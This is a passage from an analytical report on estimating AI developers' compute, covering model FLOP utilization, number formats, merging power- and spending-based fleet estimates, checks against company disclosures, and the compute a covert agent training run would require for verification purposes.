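| Jobs on 2,944 GPUs | H100s | 24.0% |
| Jobs on 5,888 GPUs | H100s | 13.6% |
| Beam pretraining (2026), running smoothly | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |
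| Beam pretraining, average over training steps | 6,144 GB300s | 18% |
| Beam, later training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens | GB300s | 13.7% |
| Beam, later training on texts of up to 512,000 tokens | GB300s | 7.7% |

The 608 jobs come from Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia, who also found an average training MFU of about 20% over two weeks on a group of the company's internal clusters. They consider 35 to 50% healthy. Nvidia has since used counters on the chips to approximate MFU. It reported an average of 17.2% for general language-model training, from a dataset of 54.8 million GPU-hours, and 30 to 40% for the best-tuned runs.

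Selection probably explains part of the decline since Llama 3. Companies tend to publish figures for their carefully tuned flagship runs, while Nvidia's averages include everyday research. But Beam was also a flagship run, and mixture-of-experts models like it tend to move a lot of data between chips for the amount of arithmetic they do. These models have become common since Llama 3, which was dense. Job size alone is a poor guide, since the jobs on 1,024 GPUs did better than most of the smaller ones.

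Even the owner of a fleet may not know its MFU. When Pedersen and colleagues did their review, only about 20% of workloads had a reported MFU, and some of those figures were badly wrong. One job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54%, apparently among the best in the fleet, but the chips' counters showed 26%. The software had counted operations as if parts of the model worked with 2,048 numbers at a time, when they worked with 512, which inflated the count about threefold. The corrected MFU was 18%. Another job had a reported MFU of 26% but a measured value of 34%.

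Such mistakes directly affect compute accounting. If a developer declares three times as many operations as a run needed, a verifier will attribute three times as many chip-hours to the run and could overlook other work done in the extra chip-hours. Hardware counters would reveal the discrepancy, but only to someone with access to the chips.

The verifier's assumption about MFU matters just as much. If a verifier knew how many operations Beam needed and assumed an MFU of 40%, it would calculate that pretraining took about 1 million GPU-hours. Pretraining actually took 3.2 million, so about two-thirds of those hours would look unexplained even though the developer was honest. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high MFU, but they list estimating the best achievable MFU for a given workload as an unsolved research problem.

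Utilization is hard to estimate partly because small mistakes can lower it so much. A team at Nvidia training a robotics model on 256 H100s had left a debugging option on, and turning it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5. An outsider who knew the model, the chips and the dates could not have guessed this.

### Number formats

AI chips can work with numbers of different precision, and they process less precise numbers faster because those take fewer bits. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. If it performs 400 trillion operations per second, its MFU is 40% by the 16-bit rating and 20% by the 8-bit rating.

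Either percentage gives the right number of operations if the analyst multiplies it by the rated speed for the same number format. Analysts can easily mix the formats, because the H100e is defined by 8-bit speed while companies usually report MFU against 16-bit speed. Multiplying a fleet's 8-bit capacity by a typical published MFU makes the estimate twice as high as it should be.

The error can be even larger with newer chips. Blackwell chips also support 4-bit arithmetic, which is rated at four times the speed of 16-bit. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* warns that a run using 4-bit numbers can have an MFU above 100% when measured against the 16-bit rating.

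The factor of 17 for Beam is the product of three smaller factors. The run achieved 12.8% of its 16-bit rating, which accounts for a factor of 7.8. Using the 8-bit rating instead doubles this. The remaining factor of 1.11 arises because Epoch AI's figure for the GB300 implies a higher rated speed than the one Reflection used.

Lower precision also speeds up real work by less than the ratings suggest. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues on a GB200, switching matrix multiplications from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers made them about 1.8 times as fast, and switching to 4-bit made them 3.4 times as fast. A whole training run may gain much less. Nvidia trained one large model on 6,144 GB200s with a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. At times it switched to 16-bit only, and operations per second stayed roughly the same. The reported MFU rose only because it was measured against a lower rating.

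For a mixed run like this one, the appropriate rated speed is an average weighted by the time each format would take at full speed. If half the operations on a GB200 are 16-bit, rated at 2,500 trillion per second, and half are 8-bit, rated at 5,000 trillion, the combined rating is 3,333 trillion rather than the midpoint of 3,750 trillion, because the 16-bit half takes two-thirds of the time. Outsiders rarely know what share of a run's operations used each format.

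### Reinforcement learning and inference

Most published MFU figures are for pretraining, but pretraining may be only a small part of a fleet's work. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces the successful attempts. The model has to write out each attempt before it can learn from it. Developers also use chips for inference (running a finished model for users), which may have taken up to half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025.

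Generating text uses chips inefficiently because a model produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read every active parameter from memory, but it performs only two operations with each. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. With 8-bit parameters, which take one byte each, that allows 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of the chip's rated speed. Processing many texts at once is more efficient because the chip uses each parameter several times per read. By this simple calculation, an H100 would need to process about 300 texts at once before its arithmetic speed became the limit. In practice, each text also needs its own memory, which restricts how many a chip can handle.

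Reading a long prompt is much more efficient than generating an answer, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. The MFU of inference therefore depends on how long the prompts and answers are and how many users are active at a time. Dean avoids this problem by estimating inference from memory speed instead of rated arithmetic speed. This works for predicting how much text a fleet can produce, but it doesn't give the number of operations.

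Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks, using some 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. About 80% of the GPUs generated over 100 million attempts, and the rest trained the model on them. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but 2% took longer than an hour, and some took more than six hours. Reflection let training continue while slow attempts finished, and discarded those that missed a deadline.

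The number of operations depends on how long the attempts were. Suppose they averaged 50,000 tokens, an invented figure. If each token took two operations per active parameter to write and six to train on, the whole stage would have needed about 9 × 10²³ operations, ignoring attention and the text the model read. That is 1.6% of what the GPUs could have done at their 16-bit rating, compared with 12.8% in pretraining. If the attempts were twice as long, the share would be 3.3%.

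If this is roughly right, reinforcement learning took more than twice as many chip-hours as pretraining but needed less than a third as many operations. An analyst who applied pretraining's MFU to all of Beam's chip-hours would greatly overestimate the operations. The reverse error is worse for a verifier, because a modest number of declared operations in reinforcement learning can legitimately use a very large number of chip-hours. The verifier would find it hard to tell from the total alone whether the chips were inefficient or doing something else.

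### A year of OpenAI's fleet

If OpenAI's fleet had stayed at 1.74 million H100e for a whole year, its ceiling at the 8-bit rating would have been:

1.74 million × 8,760 hours × 7.1 × 10¹⁸ = 1.09 × 10²⁹ operations

The table shows how three sets of assumptions reduce this ceiling. OpenAI has not disclosed these inputs, so the values are judgments based on the examples above.

| | Low | Middle | High |
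| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilization rate | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Goodput | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Number format | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| MFU in that format | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of the 8-bit ceiling | 2.3% | 6.8% | 27% |
| Operations in a year | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 7.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 × 10²⁸ |

The low case assumes the fleet spends much of its time generating text. The middle case uses the average training MFU from Nvidia's internal review. In the high case, the whole fleet uses 8-bit arithmetic about as well as Nvidia's best-tuned training runs use their chips, which seems unlikely for a company that serves so many users. The middle case may also be somewhat too high, since Beam's pretraining reached only 5.7% of its 8-bit ceiling, even with unassigned chips excluded.

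The high result is 12 times the low one. If the analyst knew that OpenAI used only 16-bit arithmetic, and MFU stayed at 30%, the high result would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁸ and the ratio would fall to 6.

These totals are for a fleet of constant size, but OpenAI's was growing quickly. Epoch AI's power-based estimates put it at 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the average for 2025 was about 900,000, so the middle estimate for that year is about 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations.

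The range in the table is wider than a 90% interval would be, because it sets every input to its lowest or highest value at the same time. Treating each input's range as an independent 90% interval, with format and MFU combined into one input, gives an error factor of about 2.5, compared with 1.32 for the size of the fleet. The two factors combine to about 2.65. Most of the error in an estimate of OpenAI's operations therefore comes from not knowing the number format and the MFU, and a perfect count of its chips would hardly narrow the estimate.

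## Combining the estimates and checking them against disclosures

Estimates from power and spending put OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100e, respectively. If their errors are at least partly independent, an analyst can combine them into a figure more precise than either.

### Merging power and spending

The usual method is a weighted average in which each estimate's weight is the inverse of its variance (the square of its error), so the more precise estimate counts for more. The errors here are ratios, so the analyst averages logarithms. A 90% interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, which gives:

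log-scale error = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

The error factor of 1.32 for power becomes 0.170, or about 17%, and the factor of 1.45 for spending becomes 0.228, or about 23%. The weights are then 64% for power and 36% for spending. If the errors are independent, the merged estimate and its error are:

1.74^0.64 × 1.64^0.36 = 1.70 million H100e

1 ÷ √(1/0.170² + 1/0.228²) = 0.136

An error of about 14% means an error factor of 1.25 and a 90% interval of 1.36 to 2.13 million H100e. The exact weights hardly matter, since weighting the two logarithms equally would only raise the error from 13.6% to 14.2%.

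Monte Carlo sampling can combine the estimates without assuming a bell curve. It draws fleet sizes from the power model and weights each draw by how well it fits the spending estimate. A draw of 1.25 million counts about half as much as a draw of 1.64 million. This is useful for estimating OpenAI's fleet because the power estimate has a long lower tail. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that the company's 1.9 GW included cooling, in which case the fleet was probably nearer 1.3 million. By a hand calculation, the spending estimate lowers that chance to about 7%.

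Another option is to pool the draws, taking half from each model. For OpenAI, the pool has a 90% interval of roughly 1.20 to 2.34 million, wider than the interval from power alone. Pooling makes sense if the analyst suspects that one model is wrong but can't tell which. Inverse-variance weighting assumes that both stated errors are correct.

The two central estimates differ by only 6%, which is less than their errors would suggest. If the errors of 17% and 23% are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 28%, and a gap of 6% or less would occur about one time in six. The agreement may be partly luck, or the errors may not be independent, so it doesn't establish the size of OpenAI's fleet to within 6%.

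### Inputs that both estimates share

The power and spending estimates both depend on the mix of chips. A larger share of Blackwells means more H100e per megawatt in the power model and more H100e per dollar in the spending model, because it implies more recent contracts, which had lower prices per H100e-hour. An analyst who assumes too large a share of Blackwells will overestimate the fleet by both methods.

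The estimates also use the same rated chip speeds. In Epoch AI's mix for OpenAI, Blackwells supply nearly two-thirds of the H100e, so a Blackwell rating 10% lower would reduce the power estimate by about 6% and the spending estimate by perhaps a similar amount. As long as everyone uses the same ratings, this difference is more a matter of definition than of error.

The spending evidence may also have already affected the power estimate, through the expected fleet size that Epoch AI used to help interpret "1.9 GW" as IT power. If so, using that evidence again to lower the 10% chance to 7% would count it twice.

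The chip mix alone causes an error of about 10% in the power estimate. If it moved the spending estimate by the same percentage in the same direction, which probably overstates the effect, the two errors would have a correlation of about 0.27. The combined estimate would then have an error of 15%, compared with 14% if the errors were uncorrelated. The table treats each distribution as lognormal, so its interval for power alone differs slightly from Epoch AI's 1.25 to 2.19 million.

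| Estimate | Log-scale error | Error factor | 90% interval (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending alone | 23% | 1.45 | 1.13–2.38 million |
| Power alone | 17% | 1.32 | 1.31–2.30 million |
| Merged, independent errors | 14% | 1.25 | 1.36–2.13 million |
| Merged, chip mix fully shared | 15% | 1.29 | 1.33–2.19 million |
| Merged, correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 1.31 | 1.31–2.25 million |

If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.75, the best weight for the spending estimate is zero, so merging it with the power estimate gains nothing. Even if the errors are independent, merging adds only a little precision, so Epoch AI's choice to use the power estimate alone seems reasonable.

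Combining the estimates cannot correct a mistake about which chips to count. If the Microsoft chips that host OpenAI's models belong in the total, both estimates are probably too low by the same amount, and so is their average.

### Which inputs matter most

With inverse-variance weights and independent errors, each estimate's share of the merged squared error equals its weight, so power accounts for 64% and spending for 36%. The table divides those shares among the inputs. The spending rows are rougher than the others because they rely on the assumption that the error in OpenAI's spending estimate splits up like the error in Anthropic's for 2024.

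| Input | Method | Share of merged squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether 1.9 GW is IT or facility power | Power | 20% |
| Price per chip-hour | Spending | 18% |
| Chip mix, through the deployment lag | Power | 17% |
| IT overhead | Power | 14% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's power total | Power | 13% |
| Growth of spending within the year | Spending | 10% |
| Reported annual spending | Spending | 8% |
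| Rounding of the power figure | Power | Under 1% |

If the chip mix affects both estimates equally, averaging them no longer reduces the error it causes. It then goes from the third-largest source of error to the largest, accounting for roughly 40% of the squared error.

No single disclosure would reduce the error much. If OpenAI confirmed that it meant IT power, the merged error factor would fall from 1.25 to about 1.22. Knowing the average price OpenAI pays per chip-hour would lower it slightly more, to 1.21, even though price ranks second in the table, because a more precise spending estimate would also get a larger weight.

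Merging the fleet estimates makes almost no difference when estimating operations instead of chips. The uncertainty about number format, MFU and idle time has an error factor of 2.54 before rounding, so using the merged estimate lowers the combined factor only from 2.65 to 2.61.

Merging the estimates also does little to settle which developer has the most compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a possible narrow lead for OpenAI over DeepMind at the end of 2025. The two intervals imply about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead. Using the merged estimate for OpenAI doesn't change that figure, because most of the uncertainty is about how Google allocates its compute internally.

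OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is clearer. Based on the intervals alone, the chance that OpenAI is ahead is about 92%, but Epoch AI considers the lead almost certain, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. The lead is also more reliable than the intervals imply because the two estimates share some errors. A mistake in IT overhead, for example, would shift both estimates in the same direction and largely cancel in the comparison.

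### The gap at the end of 2024

A year earlier, at the end of 2024, the same two methods gave different totals, 384,000 H100e from the power model and 506,000 from the spending model. If a verifier treated the power-based figure as OpenAI's declaration and the spending-based figure as the truth, 122,000 H100e would be missing, or 24% of the larger total. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI was hiding chips, and ordinary error is enough to explain the gap.

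The log-scale errors that year were about 17% for power and 29% for spending, so the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 34%. The actual difference is 28% on the same scale. If both models were sound and their errors independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about four times in ten. With the power estimate at 384,000, the spending estimate would have to reach about 670,000 for that probability to fall to one in ten.

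Rounding is another possible source of error. OpenAI published its 2024 capacity as 0.6 GW, and a rounding error of 50 MW would be 8% of that, compared with less than 3% of 1.9 GW. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart to look for more digits, but their heights matched the rounded labels.

The spending figure for 2024 is also less certain than it looks. The model uses $6.8 billion, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* had earlier relayed a report that OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill would exceed $15 billion, around three times the 2024 amount, which implies about $5 billion for 2024. With $5 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, constant growth gives a rate of $8.5 billion a year at the turn of the year instead of $10.2 billion. At the same price per chip-hour, the fleet would be about 423,000 H100e. This change alone removes two-thirds of the gap. The lower figure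 isn't clearly better, since the two reports may have defined compute spending differently, but a verifier could easily have started with either.

Merging the two original estimates for 2024 gives about 412,000 H100e, with an interval of 323,000 to 526,000.

### Anthropic's spending in its prospectus

An estimate is better supported when it matches a later disclosure than when it matches another estimate. Anthropic made several such disclosures while preparing to sell shares, because a prospectus has to report costs.

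Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports from a draft filing reviewed by Reuters in September 2026 that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $7.33 billion in 2025. That was three times the 2024 amount, which puts 2024 at about $2.4 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, cites the public version, released in October, for a compute cost of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter.

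| Period | Press figure | Disclosed figure | Press ÷ disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | 1.02 |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 0.93 |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $3 billion | About $3.3 billion | 0.90 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $6 billion (planned) | $5.6 billion | 1.07 |

The press figures were all within about 10%. Epoch AI had allowed a factor of 1.2 in either direction for the two annual totals, and both disclosures fall well inside that range.

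Some of the differences may come from forecasts or cost definitions rather than reporting errors. Epoch AI based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 costs on projections that The Information reported in December, before the year had ended. If the $6.8 billion came from the same projections, part of the 7% shortfall is a forecasting error. The definition of the cost matters about as much. Kahn, citing the same prospectus, puts research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026, 8% more than the $8.945 billion in the table's source.

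An accurate leak can still mislead if it covers only one supplier. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* reported that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion with Amazon in the first nine months of 2025. If Anthropic's total spending tripled at a steady rate over the year, about 64% of the year's $7.33 billion, or $4.7 billion, fell in those months, so Amazon received a little over half. An analyst who treated the Amazon bill as Anthropic's total and scaled it to a full year on the same growth assumption would have estimated about $4.2 billion, which is 43% too low.

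The disclosures also provide a check on the step from annual totals to a year-end rate. If Anthropic's spending grew at a constant pace, tripling each year, its 2025 total of $7.33 billion implies a rate of $12.1 billion a year at the end of 2025. Continued growth at that pace would have put spending at about $3.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion, so the extrapolation was off by only 4%.

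The higher total makes Anthropic's bill slightly easier to reconcile with its power. At $12.1 billion a year, renting the 1.19 million H100e estimated from power would cost $1.16 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.03 using the press figures. But Anthropic's 2025 costs were still only 45% of OpenAI's, while its power was about 75% of OpenAI's according to OpenAI's memo. Accurate spending figures don't resolve this disagreement, so it must come from the memo, the prices or the timing of growth.

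For more recent quarters, even an accurate bill can give an inaccurate chip count. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Techopedia, pointed out that Anthropic was getting a one-time discount on compute from SpaceX in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing that quarter's cost by an ordinary price would give too few chips.

The third quarter had the opposite problem. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that quarter's spending at nearly $10 billion. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 钛媒体, adds that $5 billion of it went to short-term commitments, at prices well above those of multi-year contracts. If the short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour (an invented ratio), dividing total spending by the long-term price would overstate the chip-hours by a third.

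### Colossus in SpaceX's filings

SpaceX's filings provide a check on estimates of its two Colossus data centers near Memphis, but the check is not fully independent because Epoch AI's chip counts come largely from the company's own statements. Those counts are 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells in Colossus 1, and two groups of 110,000 Blackwells in Colossus 2. Satellite images mainly help to date the arrival of each group. In Epoch AI's satellite-based model, only the first group in Colossus 2 was running in January 2026, and the second was online by April.

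SpaceX reported a combined capacity of 1.0 GW as of March 31, 2026. By Epoch AI's power figures, all of those chips would need about 830 MW of IT power, or 990 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Without the second group, the total would be about 580 MW of IT power, or 700 to 820 MW with cooling. The filing therefore fits the satellite timeline if the second group came online around the end of March and SpaceX included cooling in its figure.

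If the 1.0 GW was IT power instead, the IT overhead would have to be about 1.38, just above the top of Epoch AI's range. This is weak evidence about how one company reports power, and SpaceX may have had chips missing from the count. Still, it makes a 90% chance that OpenAI quoted IT power seem slightly too high.

The filings don't give a capacity for the end of 2025. With only the first group of Colossus 2 running, the two sites had 554,000 H100e. An analyst who applied the March figure to December would have counted about 832,000, or 50% too many. Epoch AI allowed a one-in-three chance that some of the second group was already running, which is the main reason its interval for SpaceX's laboratory extends further above the median than below it.

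### Anthropic's statement on training compute

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute that Claude models need, and that some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ operations, in some cases far less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

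Willison (2025) carried a correction from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted about Claude Sonnet 3.7. The company said that the model was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two statements are consistent, because a 10²⁶-FLOP model would have cost more. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit rating, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour.

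Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about model sizes and training compute, explained in the thread how an earlier guess was wrong. Nesov had thought that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov changed several assumptions at once for the new guess.

| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
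| Training cluster, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Chip utilization when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |

The effect follows from the usual six operations per active parameter and token. If the number of tokens is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, then:

operations = 6 × tokens per parameter × parameters²

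The earlier assumptions give 6 × 120 × (650 × 10⁹)² = 3.0 × 10²⁶, and the revised ones give 6 × 60 × (450 × 10⁹)² = 7.3 × 10²⁵, about a quarter as much. Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of 2, and the smaller model for a factor of 2.1. The hardware estimate also falls to about a quarter, because half as many chips running at half the rated speed perform a quarter of the operations if MFU and duration stay the same.

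The utilization rate matters because Nesov inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's profit margin on serving it. A smaller model costs less to run, so a given price and margin imply a smaller model only if the chips run less efficiently than Nesov assumed. An error in the assumed utilization rate therefore causes an error in the estimated number of parameters. The formula squares that number, so a 44% overestimate of the model's size roughly doubles the estimated operations.

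Nesov's other estimates relied on the same assumptions. The expected size of a large training run in 2027 also dropped by a factor of four, from 6 × 10²⁷ to perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Averaging several such estimates would not have revealed the problem, because they all had the same error.

None of this confirms the revised guess, which Nesov chose to fit the new limit. Several other combinations of size, tokens and efficiency would also fit that limit. Anthropic said "most" without listing the models, so Nesov is inferring that the Opus 4 series is among them. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶.

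An estimate for Mythos in *My picture of the present in AI* is therefore still unresolved. It starts from 300 MW of power, enough for 200,000 H100s, and assumes three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilization, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. With 16-bit arithmetic and 20% utilization, close to the average in Nvidia's internal review, the same chips would perform only 3 × 10²⁶. The estimate could therefore be four times too high even if the power and duration are right.

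Anthropic has since released its pretraining losses from 2023 onward, which measure how well its models predict text (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). OpenAI had released its own two weeks earlier. Nesov uses the curves to guess which models are continuations of older ones, but outsiders can't convert a loss into operations without knowing how efficient the training was. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but has no access to their data, so estimates for other developers may not be too high by the same factor.

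The statement also doesn't change the estimates of Anthropic's fleet. The 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to the company at the end of 2025 could supply seventy million chip-hours in about two and a half days, so even a large error about one run would barely affect the total. The fact that a run can take up so little of the total also makes small covert runs more worrying.

### How far the checks go

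Only three of these later facts, including Amazon's disclosure about Trainium2, can be compared with a published 90% interval for the same quantity. Anthropic's costs in 2024 and 2025 fell well inside their intervals, and Amazon's 1.4 million chips fell just inside. If such intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, the chance that all three would contain it is 73%. If they contain it only 60% of the time, the chance is still 22%. Ruling out a rate of 70% at the usual 5% level would take nine correct intervals in a row.

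The checks are also not independent. The two annual cost figures came from the same news outlet, and Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

The size of the errors is probably more informative than how many estimates were close. Press reports of spending were within about 10% of the filings, and Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's shipments was about 7% below Huang's figures when measured in computing power. The Trainium2 estimate, which relied on more guesswork, was 1.8 times too high. Nesov's training estimate was more than 3 times too high if Anthropic's limit applies to those models. Errors grew with the number of unobserved steps between the evidence and the answer, as expected from the error calculations.

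Companies disclose only what they choose to or what securities law requires, so most checks so far have been of financial figures. Anthropic's prospectus confirmed its spending, but outsiders still have to guess the price per chip-hour, which is the largest source of error when estimating a fleet from spending.

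## How much compute a covert agent training run needs

Whether an error in a fleet estimate matters to a verifier depends on how much compute a covert run would take, which depends on the developer's goal. Turning an existing model into an agent can take much less compute than training a frontier model from scratch. A research program that competes with declared developers takes more compute than most single runs because it also needs compute for experiments.

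A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic at an MFU of 40% takes about 70 million H100-hours, which is about 8,000 H100-years, or 32,500 H100s for 90 days. At 688 H100s per megawatt, those chips need 47 MW of IT power. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour costs $140 million. By Josh You's figures, that is about a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2023 ($433 million), but 1.4% of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

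A project that has to buy its chips pays much more up front. 32,500 H100s cost $0.8 to $1 billion at $25,000 to $32,000 each. A developer that hides the run on chips it already has pays neither price, but loses the other work those chips would have done.

A developer can also spread the same run over a year, which reduces the cluster it needs to 8,000 H100s and 12 MW. With GB200s, a 90-day run needs about 12,900 chips and 27 MW.

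The reference case is closer to a minimum than to an average, because few runs are that efficient. Beam's pretraining took about 920 H100-years at Epoch AI's conversion rate, more than three times what it would have needed at 40% MFU. Adding the reinforcement learning brings the total to 2,900 H100-years. A verifier should still work from the low figure, because if it overestimates how many chips a run needs, it may dismiss a cluster that is large enough.

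### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

A developer that has openly pretrained a model already has the starting point for a covert agent. OpenAI's older models suggest that the developer could gain a lot from reinforcement learning alone.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in capability. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical losses, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A later model, o3, scored 149 with a barely lower loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three but scored only 137.

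Early versions of this training took much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI estimated, in a joint post with Google DeepMind's policy writers, that the reasoning training for o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, although it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, took about one-fifth as much compute as pretraining and raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from 10% to 71%.

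If training an agent took one-fifth of the chip time of Beam's pretraining, it would need about 180 H100-years, or 750 H100s for 90 days. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that reinforcement learning uses chips as efficiently as pretraining, and because contest problems are much shorter than the tasks developers want agents to do.

Beam itself is a better guide, since some of its attempts at a task lasted hours. Reflection used 7 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which equals about 2,000 H100-years, or 8,100 H100e for 90 days.

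The compute needed rises roughly in proportion to the model's active parameters. Beam has 23.4 billion, and Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 series is 450 billion, 19 times as many. For a model that size, the same number of attempts of the same length would take about 38,000 H100-years, nearly five times the reference case for a full training run. So reinforcement learning is not always the job that needs the least compute, though a developer without enough hidden chips could pick a smaller model or make fewer attempts.

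Figures from the o1 period also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would go from using a tenth as much compute as pretraining to using the same amount in about four to seven months.

Some of the work may not need hidden chips. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and Epoch AI notes that rules on training compute typically leave out the compute used for the larger model. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Developers also train models on text that other models generated. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget.

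A developer could produce this material on declared chips while serving customers, and use hidden chips only for the final training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers separately report the customer-serving compute whose output is later used in training. Otherwise, that compute would look like ordinary business.

### A full training run at the frontier

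A plausible range for a full run is 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. According to Anthropic's disclosure, most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶, some far less. The company gave no lower limit, so the low end of the range is a judgment. The high end is Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has put off until January 2027. Nesov also uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5, released in June 2026.

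A training run of 10²⁵ operations at the reference efficiency needs 3,250 H100s for 90 days and about 5 MW of power. The largest run in the range would need nearly 490,000 H100s and 710 MW, comparable to the largest AI campuses operating at the end of 2025.

MFU matters less here than the choice of model, but it still matters. At the 12.8% MFU that Beam's pretraining achieved, counting interruptions, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 100,000 H100s instead of 32,500.

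### A research program

One successful run does not keep a developer competitive for long. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. If half of its year-end fleet was also used for this, that would be 870,000 H100e, close to the 1 million or so that Epoch AI tentatively attributes to DeepMind's research.

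The share depends on what counts as research. Dean and Larsen's "capabilities compute" includes experiments, data generation and filtering, training, and any internal use of models that supports these. Their example disclosure, which uses invented numbers, allocates 64% of compute to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. If OpenAI's real share were 64%, its research would have used 1.1 million H100e. Developers may provide better figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company has begun to publish, and says outside evaluators will monitor them.

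Another approach is to estimate how many chips a secret project could get. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario, which the group recommends but does not forecast, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Its model of covert projects assumes that China starts competently diverting chips a year before an agreement and that the US competently enforces its own policies. Under these assumptions, China gets 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without the US finding unambiguous evidence.

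After publication, readers discussed a median of 1.5 million H100e. That number does not account for the chance that the US detects the project later, and it applies to a much larger world fleet than today's. The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, a year before the agreement takes full effect. In the branch about a covert Chinese project, that project has only about 500,000 H100e.

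Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate as 98.5% of existing chips traced and 1.5% missing. The 1.5% figure is near the top of the 80% interval, so it shouldn't be read as the expected loss. The interval corresponds to 20,000 to 280,000 missing H100e out of the roughly 20 million that existed at the end of 2025. Even 20,000 could finish the reference run in about five months.

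These are estimates of how much compute a project could obtain, not how much it needs. In the scenario, 500,000 H100e is not enough for the secret project to compete. AI research uses about 100 million of the world's 200 million H100e, 200 times what the project has, and the project takes more than ten years to make the progress that leading developers would have made in about one. At the end of 2025, 500,000 H100e would have been more than half of OpenAI's research compute.

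The table puts all the cases on the same scale. The program rows cover only 90 days of work that would last years, and their power figures are based on OpenAI's 2025 chip mix. The other rows are based on H100s.

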